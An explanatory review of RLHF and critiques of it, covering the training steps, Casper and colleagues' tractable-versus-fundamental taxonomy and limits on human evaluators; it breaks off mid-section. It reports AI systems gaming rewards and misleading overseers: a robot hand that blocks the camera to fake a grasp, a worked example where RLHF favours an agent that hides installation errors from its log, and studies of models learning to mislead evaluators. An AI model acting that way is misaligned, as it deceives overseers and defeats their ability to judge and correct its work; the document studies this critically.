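# Critical Reviews of RLHF: Its Fundamental Limitations and Its Place in AI Alignment

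## What RLHF does and why it came to be called alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers collect ratings of the system's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the system until its outputs receive high predicted ratings. Most people encounter RLHF-trained systems as chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the language models fine-tuned with RLHF.

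Alignment is a broader term than RLHF and refers to the problem of making an AI system's objectives match those of people, by any method. In much of the technical literature, however, "aligning" a model often means training it with RLHF or a closely related method. Critics object to the technique and to this usage, and both objections depend on what RLHF optimises.

### The base model

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Pretraining, the first stage, runs the model on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters at each position to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write out the mathematics and note that pretraining gives every token equal weight, whatever its quality. The resulting base model cannot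 distinguish outputs that people like from those they dislike.

If a user types "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?", a base model may answer the question. It may also continue with more laundry questions, since web pages often list questions together, or with a forum argument about detergents. All of these are plausible continuations of the text, which is all that pretraining optimises for.

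Many developers next apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample questions. It will now usually answer the question about the jumper. But imitation shows the model only the best responses, with no weaker ones for comparison, as Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*. They count this stage as the first step of RLHF. Casper and colleagues treat all training before the feedback as an optional step zero, which leaves three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Practice supports the shorter count. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left out the supervised stage and still obtained a working assistant, as they report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

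### The three steps

The first step is to collect human judgements. The model writes two replies to the question about the jumper. Reply A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water with a little wool detergent. Reply B is just as fluent but recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. An evaluator, a person who rates or compares outputs for training, reads both and picks A. That choice is recorded as a preference label. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two candidate replies at every turn. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, evaluators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024). Each ranking was then split into pairs, giving six pairs for four replies and 36 for nine.

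The second step turns these labels into a score. A reward model is typically itself a language model, fine-tuned to take a prompt and a reply and return a single number. Evaluators in this scheme never supply such a number; they only choose. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and P(A ≻ B) is the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Larger differences bring the probability closer to 100% without reaching it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the rule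 to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict how often the stronger player wins.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. Suppose the model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of −0.5. The difference is 2, so it predicts that an evaluator will choose A 88% of the time. If the evaluator chose A, the loss for this pair, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, is 0.13. If the two scores had been reversed, the prediction for A would have been 12% and the loss 2.13, and the next update would have raised A's score relative to B's. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

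The rule uses probabilities because evaluators are noisy and often disagree. Those who labelled the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Wang, Bi and colleagues. To allow for error, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are. The standard framework makes a stronger assumption, that the human's desires are consistent with some reward function, which the reward model then approximates. Much of the later criticism concerns this assumption. Casper and colleagues describe the framework this way and warn that it fails to reflect reality in several ways.

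The third step trains the chatbot itself. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and reward, calls such a system a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is a reply from the policy π, and E is the average over many prompts and replies. The first term is the average score that the reward model gives the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it compares the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model π_ref, normally the model before this step, and β sets how strongly the penalty counts.

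For a single reply, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one. Wang, Bi and colleagues report that the developers of InstructGPT favoured a β between 0.01 and 0.02. If training has made each token of a 100-token reply twice as likely, the logarithm is about 69, and at a β of 0.02 the reply loses roughly 1.4 points, which is most of the gap between replies A and B. If β were zero, the policy could move towards any replies that the reward model scores highly, however unlikely they were before training. If β were very large, the policy would hardly change at all. Wang, Zhong and colleagues say the term is included because of over-optimisation, in which a higher predicted score no longer brings better replies past some point.

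During training, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. An algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make replies with a high net score more likely, which favours advice like reply A over advice like reply B. The reward model can also score replies on subjects that evaluators never compared, such as candle wax on linen, so training affects those replies too. Developers often repeat these steps. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week on comparisons of the newest models' replies.

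RLHF trains the policy to maximise the evaluators' predicted approval, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective has no separate term for truth, safety or anyone's values. These affect it only to the extent that they influenced the evaluators' choices and the reward model learned the pattern.

### What the procedure gained

The case for RLHF is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't perform or define. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer who writes the reward by hand must define success as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what anyone wanted. Training on demonstrations fails when the task is hard for a person to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body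 very different from a human one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it is hard for a system trained on demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Comparisons, by contrast, took people little time. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Using human feedback directly as the reward would have been impractical, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. A learned reward model supplied the reward instead, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Agents learned most of the standard tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours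 of human time. With about an hour of feedback, they learned new behaviours, including a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward.

The advantage carries over to language, and is arguably larger there, because nobody has a formula for good advice about a stained jumper. Older automatic measures of text quality, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count overlaps with a reference text, and their scores may not agree with human preference. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and their results supported this. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of their best model to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers advise caution about how far this extends to real tasks. Small models did worse on standard tests after the training, a loss known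 as the "alignment tax", but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when tested without worked examples and equally well with them. Bai and colleagues concluded that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

### How the technique took the name of the goal

That last phrase treats alignment as a goal of fine-tuning. Five years earlier, in 2017, Christiano and colleagues made a more modest claim. They mentioned concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of reinforcement-learning systems, and wrote that successfully communicating human objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots, not on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to papers of 2021 and 2022, and observe that Christiano and colleagues wrote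 of preference-based reinforcement learning. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, credits Christiano and colleagues with "a foundational paradigm for modern LLM alignment" and with gains in the helpfulness and safety of instruction following.

Bai and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for describing RLHF as alignment. They wrote that they had "pragmatically defined an aligned assistant" as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, a definition that has itself been criticized. A footnote added that the assistant must have these qualities "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", rather than just behave well in some limited contexts. Their measurements, however, relied on crowdworkers who interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" largely as they saw fit, and the reward model learned from those workers' choices. Bai and colleagues acknowledged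 this gap. They worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface" and called for the development of methods beyond human feedback. These reservations were repeated less widely than the phrase "alignment training", which the same paper uses as the ordinary name for what they did.

Method surveys, which organise the field by training technique, then built the phrase into their structure. In July 2023, the same month as the critical review by Casper and colleagues, Wang, Zhong and colleagues published a survey that describes the aim as "aligning LLMs with human expectations". Its chapter on "Alignment Training" covers supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and its variants, and low-rank adaptation, which saves memory by updating only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation has no particular connection with human expectations, so it belongs in the chapter only if alignment means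 the fine-tuning stage itself.

*Large Language Models* (2024), a general survey, defines alignment broadly as "the process of steering AI systems towards human goals, preferences, and principles", then goes straight to RLHF and its AI-feedback counterpart as the two popular approaches. Raschka's tutorial, *LLM Training*, lists the stages of building a chatbot as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and "Alignment". One exception is *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which also describes "alignment techniques" that make behaviour "consistent with human values", but covers interpretability and adversarial attacks, which a list of training methods would leave out.

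The survey by Wang, Bi and colleagues uses "alignment" loosely, describing its target at different points as human expectation, human values, human preferences and users' intents. These can conflict. The survey gives instructions for committing illegal acts as an example of an undesired response, but a model that supplies them to someone who asked for them follows the user's intent while violating most accounts of human values. The survey can compare methods without settling which target is meant because it compares them on 13 technical features, such as whether the reward model is explicit or implicit and whether feedback arrives in pairs or lists. None of these features measures whether training brought the model closer to any of the four targets.

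Evidence of progress can be just as narrow. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls direct preference optimisation, which does without the separate reward model, an increasingly attractive choice for large-scale alignment. The scores behind this judgement come from summarising text and from steering the sentiment of film reviews, where the newer method earned a reward of 0.72 against 0.53 for RLHF. These tasks are fair tests of an optimiser, but they give only weak evidence about whether a system shares anyone's goals.

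Calling RLHF "alignment" has some justification, since a survey has to limit its scope and engineers cannot optimise "human values" without choosing a measurable proxy. But "this model is aligned" can now describe either how developers trained a model or how it behaves, and a reader may take the first for the second. Casper and colleagues list models that had been through RLHF and still revealed private information, invented facts and gave way to adversarial prompts. They therefore ask researchers to examine the relationship between RLHF as an alignment strategy and RLHF as an engineering tool. Some method surveys acknowledge the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, say that the power of RLHF to resolve alignment problems is debated, and refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the details. The terminology has also begun to shift. Wang, Bi and colleagues later retitled their survey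 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, dropping the word "alignment", and now treat RLHF as one method alongside training on automatically verifiable rewards.

There are far fewer critical reviews of RLHF than method surveys. The most comprehensive, by Casper and colleagues (2023), catalogues problems with the evaluators, the reward model and the policy, and proposes complementary safeguards and disclosure rules. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, examine the assumptions about preference that reward models inherited from economics and other fields. Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, focus on the reward model and its errors. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, question whether helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness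 can serve as the goals of alignment.

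## What counts as a fundamental limitation

The review by Casper and colleagues has 32 authors and covers more than 250 papers. It groups the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of reward model and policy. The authors also label each problem "tractable" or "fundamental", and an appendix gives a short reason for each label. Of the 23 entries in the appendix, 13 are labeled tractable and 10 fundamental. The table below paraphrases the entries and marks the five labels that the authors call marginal.

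| Where it arises | Problem | Label | Reason in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Representative evaluators who give good feedback are hard to find | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| | Some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| | A single evaluator can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
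| | Evaluators make simple mistakes | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions help, though mistakes never stop |
| | Evaluators see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show them all that the policy observed |
| | Evaluators cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited |
| | Models can mislead evaluators | Fundamental | People stay fallible, especially under optimisation pressure |
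| | Data collection can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Better curation |
| | Cost trades off against quality | Fundamental | Good, diverse examples take more effort |
| | Richness of feedback trades off against efficiency | Fundamental | Richer feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | No model captures context perfectly, and a reward may be the wrong form |
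| | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | "Trivial": a limit of alignment itself |
| | Reward models misgeneralise even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Finite samples cannot cover every case |
| | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Always possible if the reward is imperfect |
| | Reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate | Tractable | Thorough and expensive evaluations |
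| Policy | Policies are hard to optimise | Tractable | Advances in reinforcement learning |
| | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) | Robust optimisation |
| | Policies can fail in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) | Finite samples cannot cover every case |
| | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Fundamental | Power is useful to agents |
| | The base model brings in its own biases | Tractable | Better base models |
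| | Training narrows the range of outputs | Tractable | Methods that match a target distribution |
| Joint training | Policy and reward model shift each other's data | Tractable | Synchronous learning and other strategies |
| | Efficiency is hard to balance against overfitting | Tractable | Better training methods |

Four of the five reward model problems are classed as fundamental, compared with four of the ten for human feedback, two of the six for the policy and none for joint training. One label has changed since the first version. Casper and colleagues originally listed reward misgeneralisation, in which a reward model fits its training labels but scores new outputs wrongly, as tractable, and Shen and colleagues repeated that label in September 2023. With the older label, there would be 14 tractable problems and nine fundamental ones.

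### The criterion

Casper and colleagues call problems fundamental when "overcoming them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". They call problems tractable when developers could reasonably address them by improving how they carry out RLHF.

The sentence after this definition contains what must be a slip. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that better practice can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, but then write that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF", and they repeat those words in the appendix. They must have meant "could not", because the next sentence concludes that developers should either avoid these problems by not using RLHF or compensate for them with other safety measures. That advice would make no sense if RLHF could solve the problems. They write in their closing discussion that RLHF cannot fully solve them, and repeated the point in a September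 2023 summary.

Read this way, the label makes a fairly modest claim. A developer may reduce reward hacking a great deal with a better reward model and a well-chosen KL penalty, and the problem will still count as fundamental, because an imperfect reward always leaves some room for it. The appendix supports each label with a sentence or two of argument and offers no proofs. (Other researchers have tried to supply proofs, under assumptions of their own.)

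"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" defends its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as a practical one. A footnote calls the distinction "soft" and gives the example of evaluators' simple mistakes, which count as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even though nobody can eliminate them. The labels are meant to guide effort. Tractable problems are a reason for concerted work and optimism, and fundamental ones are a reason to look outside RLHF. The authors also expect later developments to supersede some of their technical claims.

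Later restatements are somewhat less tentative. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe tractable challenges as solvable within RLHF and fundamental ones as requiring an alternative. They also caution that the catalogue covers the technical side of training and leaves out how users interact with the finished system. Shen and colleagues go further and write that fundamental challenges have to be solved by other methods of outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right training objective. This assumes that some other objective would solve them. But one of the ten entries concerns policies that fail in deployment even though every reward in training was correct, and a better objective can't fix that. Shen and colleagues do not include that entry in their own list of fundamental challenges.

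### Three senses of "fundamental"

The criterion tests only whether some form of RLHF could overcome a problem, not whether another method could. A problem might meet it because only a different method could avoid the problem, or because no method could. It might also be a trade-off, where a larger budget allows a better compromise but never removes the need for one. Based on the reasons in the appendix, another method could avoid four of the ten problems, no method could avoid another four, and the remaining two are trade-offs, although several of these classifications are open to dispute.

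The appendix says that solving the problem of evaluating difficult tasks would mean no longer using human feedback in the way RLHF does, which is possible for some tasks. A developer training a model to write programs can run each program on a set of tests and reward the ones that pass, so no evaluator has to spot the bugs. There is no such test for legal advice or an essay. Having another AI system do the rating helps less than it seems to, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, someone must then make sure that system is itself aligned.

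A method that did not optimise for approval would also avoid part of the problem of models misleading evaluators. Evaluators would be just as fallible, but training would not push the model towards answers that fool them. Under RLHF, if a confident wrong answer wins more approval than a hesitant right one, training makes confident wrong answers more likely.

Reward hacking also depends on optimisation. A model that only imitates a curated set of good answers has no reward to exploit. Casper and colleagues say that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards, so a developer who went back to hand-written rewards could make the problem worse. To avoid reward hacking, the developer has to stop optimising hard against an imperfect score, wherever the score comes from.

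The last escapable limitation is that one person's values are hard to express as a reward function. Part of the difficulty comes from the reward hypothesis, which assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number. A method that used no such number would avoid this part, but what people want would still depend on circumstances that no model fully captures.

The reasons given for the four entries that no method could escape barely mention RLHF. The appendix gives almost the same explanation for misgeneralisation by the reward model and by the policy: a finite sample cannot perfectly represent an unlimited range of cases, and deployment conditions will always differ from training conditions. This explanation applies equally to other learned systems, such as spam filters. For power-seeking, the only reason given is that power is instrumentally useful for agents, meaning that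 it helps with almost any goal. That argument doesn't depend on human feedback or a reward model, and giving up RLHF would address it only if developers also stopped building agents.

Casper and colleagues call the entry on the diversity of society "trivial" and concede that it is a broader limitation of AI alignment itself. Part of the entry is still specific to the usual form of RLHF, which uses a *single* reward function. A developer could train several reward models for different groups or objectives, and Casper and colleagues recommend research on this. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, as with any method of alignment.

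The remaining problems are trade-offs. Comparing two replies is quick but doesn't show how much better the chosen reply is, while a written critique gives far more information but takes more effort. Long conversations cost more to rate than short ones, so developers tend to collect fewer of them, and RLHF then improves the model's behaviour in them less. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing demands on RLHF, notes that attempts to make it more robust or more inclusive tend to need many more human labels and training steps, which quickly raises the cost. These trade-offs don't mark a point at which RLHF stops working, and any method that pays people for judgements has the same costs.

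The three senses call for different responses. Casper and colleagues advise developers to avoid fundamental problems by not using RLHF or to compensate for them with other safeguards, but developers can avoid only the four escapable problems this way. Changing the training method does little about the four general limits, so developers can only compensate for those. For the trade-offs, they have to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

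The distinction is easily lost when the review is cited. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that rates RLHF as highly effective at constraining what models do, cites the review for three fundamental limitations: the limited abilities of evaluators, specification gaming (closely related to reward hacking) and the difficulty of representing diverse preferences as a reward function. Replacing RLHF can avoid the first two, but not the third, which the review attributes to alignment in general.

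### Where the labels are inconsistent

Several labels are hard to reconcile with one another, even for a soft distinction. The clearest case is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. Casper and colleagues label this problem tractable, reasoning that robust optimisation can address it. They also say that certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee against a defined class of attacks, has proved intractable in practice for realistic threats. Yet they label the problem of policies that fail in deployment fundamental, while saying that developers can and should address it with better sampling, although perfect coverage is impossible.

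Better methods help with both adversarial attacks and misgeneralisation, but nobody has found a complete solution to either. Their labels differ because the standards differ. Adversarial attacks, like evaluators' mistakes, count as tractable if developers can make progress on them, while misgeneralisation would count as tractable only if developers could eliminate it. Applying the stricter standard throughout would make evaluators' mistakes fundamental, and probably adversarial attacks too. The looser standard would make both misgeneralisation entries tractable, which may be why the label for the reward model changed.

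Covering every case is logically impossible, whereas the failure to certify robustness only reflects what people have managed so far. This difference would justify giving the two problems separate labels, but it does not explain why the appendix lists simple mistakes as tractable while saying that human evaluators can *never* fully overcome them.

The appendix also treats cost unevenly. It classifies the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental because better data takes more effort, but it classifies the difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models as tractable because developers can carry out thorough, expensive evaluations. In both cases the remedy is to spend more. Joint training also involves a trade-off, which the appendix classifies as tractable. If developers collect fresh preference labels too often, they waste information in the old ones, and if they wait too long,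 the policy drifts into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Casper and colleagues explain that developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. The test relies on human approval, which is also what the reward model learned from, so whatever fooled the evaluators during training can fool them again. A larger budget for the same kind of test would not remove that overlap, so money may not be the main obstacle to evaluating reward models. On this reading, the tractable problem of evaluating reward models includes one of the fundamental problems.

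Partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the model did, similarly overlaps with a fundamental problem. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls partial observability tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observed, though it notes that this may be hard to present in a form people can follow. Showing everything is easy for a two-paragraph reply, but if a system has read thousands of files and run hundreds of commands, the full record may be available and still be too long for anyone to read. The paper acknowledges that limits on time and attention can have the same effect as missing information. The problem is then the same as that of evaluating difficult tasks, which the paper labels fundamental.

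Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the 32 authors, had earlier tried sorting the problems another way, by predicting in his *Compendium of problems with RLHF* which would fade and which would grow. He expected one kind of error to disappear, though not with high confidence, and others to become more salient. Readers can check these predictions against later models much more easily than they can check whether a problem could ever be *fully* solved.

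### What the name covers

Whether a problem is fundamental depends on which methods count as RLHF as well as on facts about training. A problem is fundamental if none of those methods can overcome it, so a broader definition of RLHF can remove problems from the list of fundamental problems but cannot add any. If the definition included every possible method, only the general limits, which no method can overcome, would remain.

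Casper and colleagues use the name RLHF only for methods that combine all three steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) falls outside this definition because it has no separate reward model, and they cite the paper that introduced it among supervised techniques that can complement or replace reinforcement learning. A developer who switches to DPO has therefore adopted "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF" while keeping the same evaluators and labels. There is no longer a separate reward model to misgeneralise, but the policy still has to generalise from those labels to prompts that nobody rated.

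Others define RLHF more broadly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes DPO and several related methods in its list of RLHF's limitations. It warns that these methods depend on how well the dataset covers the range of behaviour and may not generalise beyond it. It also covers AI feedback, where a model replaces the human evaluators and passes on its own biases. Under this definition, both DPO and AI feedback still count as RLHF. Much disagreement about whether RLHF is enough for alignment comes from how broadly people define it, because RLHF is plainly insufficient under a narrow definition but plainly useful under a very broad one.

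A limitation can be fundamental without being specific to RLHF. Casper and colleagues give the joint training of the reward model and policy as an example of a challenge that is rather unique to RLHF, but they label both joint-training problems "tractable". They attribute many of the other challenges to machine learning in general, and some to alignment itself. The problems most specific to RLHF are therefore among those its users could fix, while many of the fundamental ones would remain if a developer switched to another method. An early reader asked whether the paper's case for transparency applied more to RLHF than to other safety techniques, and one author agreed that transparency's core advantages did not.

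These points weaken the argument that a different method would do better than RLHF, though they don't make the listed problems any less serious for a system trained with it. To support that argument, a critic has to identify the part of the procedure that causes the problem, such as human judgement, the learned score or the optimisation against it, and show that the proposed replacement doesn't use that part.

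## What human evaluators can and cannot judge

Each preference label records one person's judgement of an output, so the reward model also learns from that person's mistakes. An evaluator limit is a failure of judgement that remains even when the evaluator is honest and knows what they want. It can come from carelessness, missing information, or a task beyond the evaluator's ability. The term excludes sabotage, unstable or absent preferences, and disagreements caused by different standards.

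Casper and colleagues attribute evaluators' carelessness to boredom, fading attention, time pressure and the strain of reading model outputs. Evaluators paid per example earn more by hurrying, and some people in similar jobs now use a chatbot to do the work, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

The harm from evaluators' mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose inattentive evaluators pick the worse of two replies 30% of the time. The better reply still wins 70% of its comparisons, so with enough labels the reward model will rank it first, though by a smaller margin. Mistakes that evaluators share do not cancel out. If most of them skim and mistake length for quality, more labels will reinforce the wrong ranking. Casper and colleagues give the example of evaluators who are asked to select text that meets certain constraints and may come to favour evasive answers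 with little content. Better pay and quality checks can reduce both kinds of mistake, but shared ones are harder to notice because the evaluators who make them agree with one another.

### Missing information

Casper and colleagues retell the case of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators watched two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, and the evaluators could not tell the difference on the screen. The task was easy, and the same evaluators would have seen the failure from a second angle. The hand did not need any representation of the people watching it. Training made movements that looked like grasps more frequent because they scored well.

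Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of such cases. They point out that users of ChatGPT rate its answers without seeing the web pages that the model read. In their formal setting, the agent sees everything that happens and the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms beliefs about what probably happened and tends to prefer whichever outcome has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the gap and fits a score as if the evaluator had seen everything. The score it learns is

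G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here s is what happened and o is the part the evaluator saw. B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to a possible explanation s′, G(s′) is how good that explanation would be if it were true, and the sum runs over all explanations. The formula gives the value events appear to have to the evaluator. More labels would not correct this value, since Lang and colleagues derive the formula for an unlimited supply of comparisons.

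"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates its results by more, on average, and it looks better overall. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates its results by less, on average, but the results are truly worse. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but the time is badly spent because none is left to discuss what to do next.

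Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF ranks an inferior policy above the best one, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. A policy's apparent quality equals its true quality plus the evaluator's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if a worse policy looks better than another, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The result also applies to DPO.

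One of their examples shows both failures. An agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth 11 in total, and a failure with an error message is worth −4. The agent can also switch off error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the evaluator would object to the concealment if they knew about it. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

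Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. The evaluator then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Installing with normal logging is worth 3.5, the average of 11 and −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Installing with errors hidden is worth 3, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% confident that a silent log conceals a failure.

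Such suspicion has its own cost. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means concealment will misread this sensible decision:

| Agent's choice | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
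| Install, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second setting, RLHF selects the logged installation, which will probably fail, an example of overjustification. It does so because the evaluator prefers a visible failure to an unexplained lack of output. The right level of suspicion depends on what the agent does, so neither trust nor distrust is safe in general. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves could give correct feedback without looking at the log, but they call that case unrealistic.

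### Is partial observability tractable?

Casper and colleagues' label "tractable" depends on developers showing evaluators everything, and the theorem does not contradict it. If evaluators see and understand the whole record, only one explanation remains, and the apparent value equals the true value. Lang and colleagues describe what happens when developers show evaluators only part of the record.

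A developer who can't show evaluators everything might try to correct for this by working out what they believe when they see each log and accounting for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues show that this only sometimes recovers the true values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The labels therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward function that gives a huge value to success with errors hidden, and a correspondingly low one to success with errors logged, fits the feedback perfectly. An agent trained on it would hide errors even though the developer had modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

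Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, one of which they attribute to luck. The learning system was given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, whereas real evaluators' beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has written them down. According to another theorem, small errors in estimating these beliefs do little damage, but only where the labels leave no ambiguity.

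The label "tractable" is right for the robot hand, where a second camera would have been enough. It is much less convincing for an agent whose full record is too long to read, because modelling what the evaluator missed isn't a dependable substitute for showing it. Developers could still inspect some cases fully at high cost and rely on partial views for the rest, an alternative Lang and colleagues mention. Budget would then limit how many cases could be inspected fully.

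### Tasks that are too hard

Full information helps evaluators little if they cannot understand it. Casper and colleagues class this limitation as fundamental. Their main evidence is an OpenAI experiment by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Casper and colleagues report that evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, despite having unlimited time.

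To test directly for missed errors, Saunders and colleagues asked people to summarise some aspect of a passage honestly, and then to write a second summary with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Other evaluators read these summaries and wrote down every fault they could find. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Working alone, they found the planted flaw in 27% of cases, give or take 5 points. Because people had planted these flaws to mislead, the rate may differ for a model's ordinary errors.

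The task was also probably not beyond anyone's ability. The passages ran to between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens, a few pages of text, and the people who wrote the flaws could see them. Evaluators were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some of the misses may have come from incomplete reading. The experiment shows that removing the time limit does not make people thorough, but not that they were incapable of the judgement, as a limit on human cognitive capacity would imply.

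In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the answer was correct, with access to the passage. They were native English speakers hired through a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from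 a model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of arguments on this task and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they approximated one with a simple rule. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between human evaluators.

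The study compared 250 questions per task before and after training:

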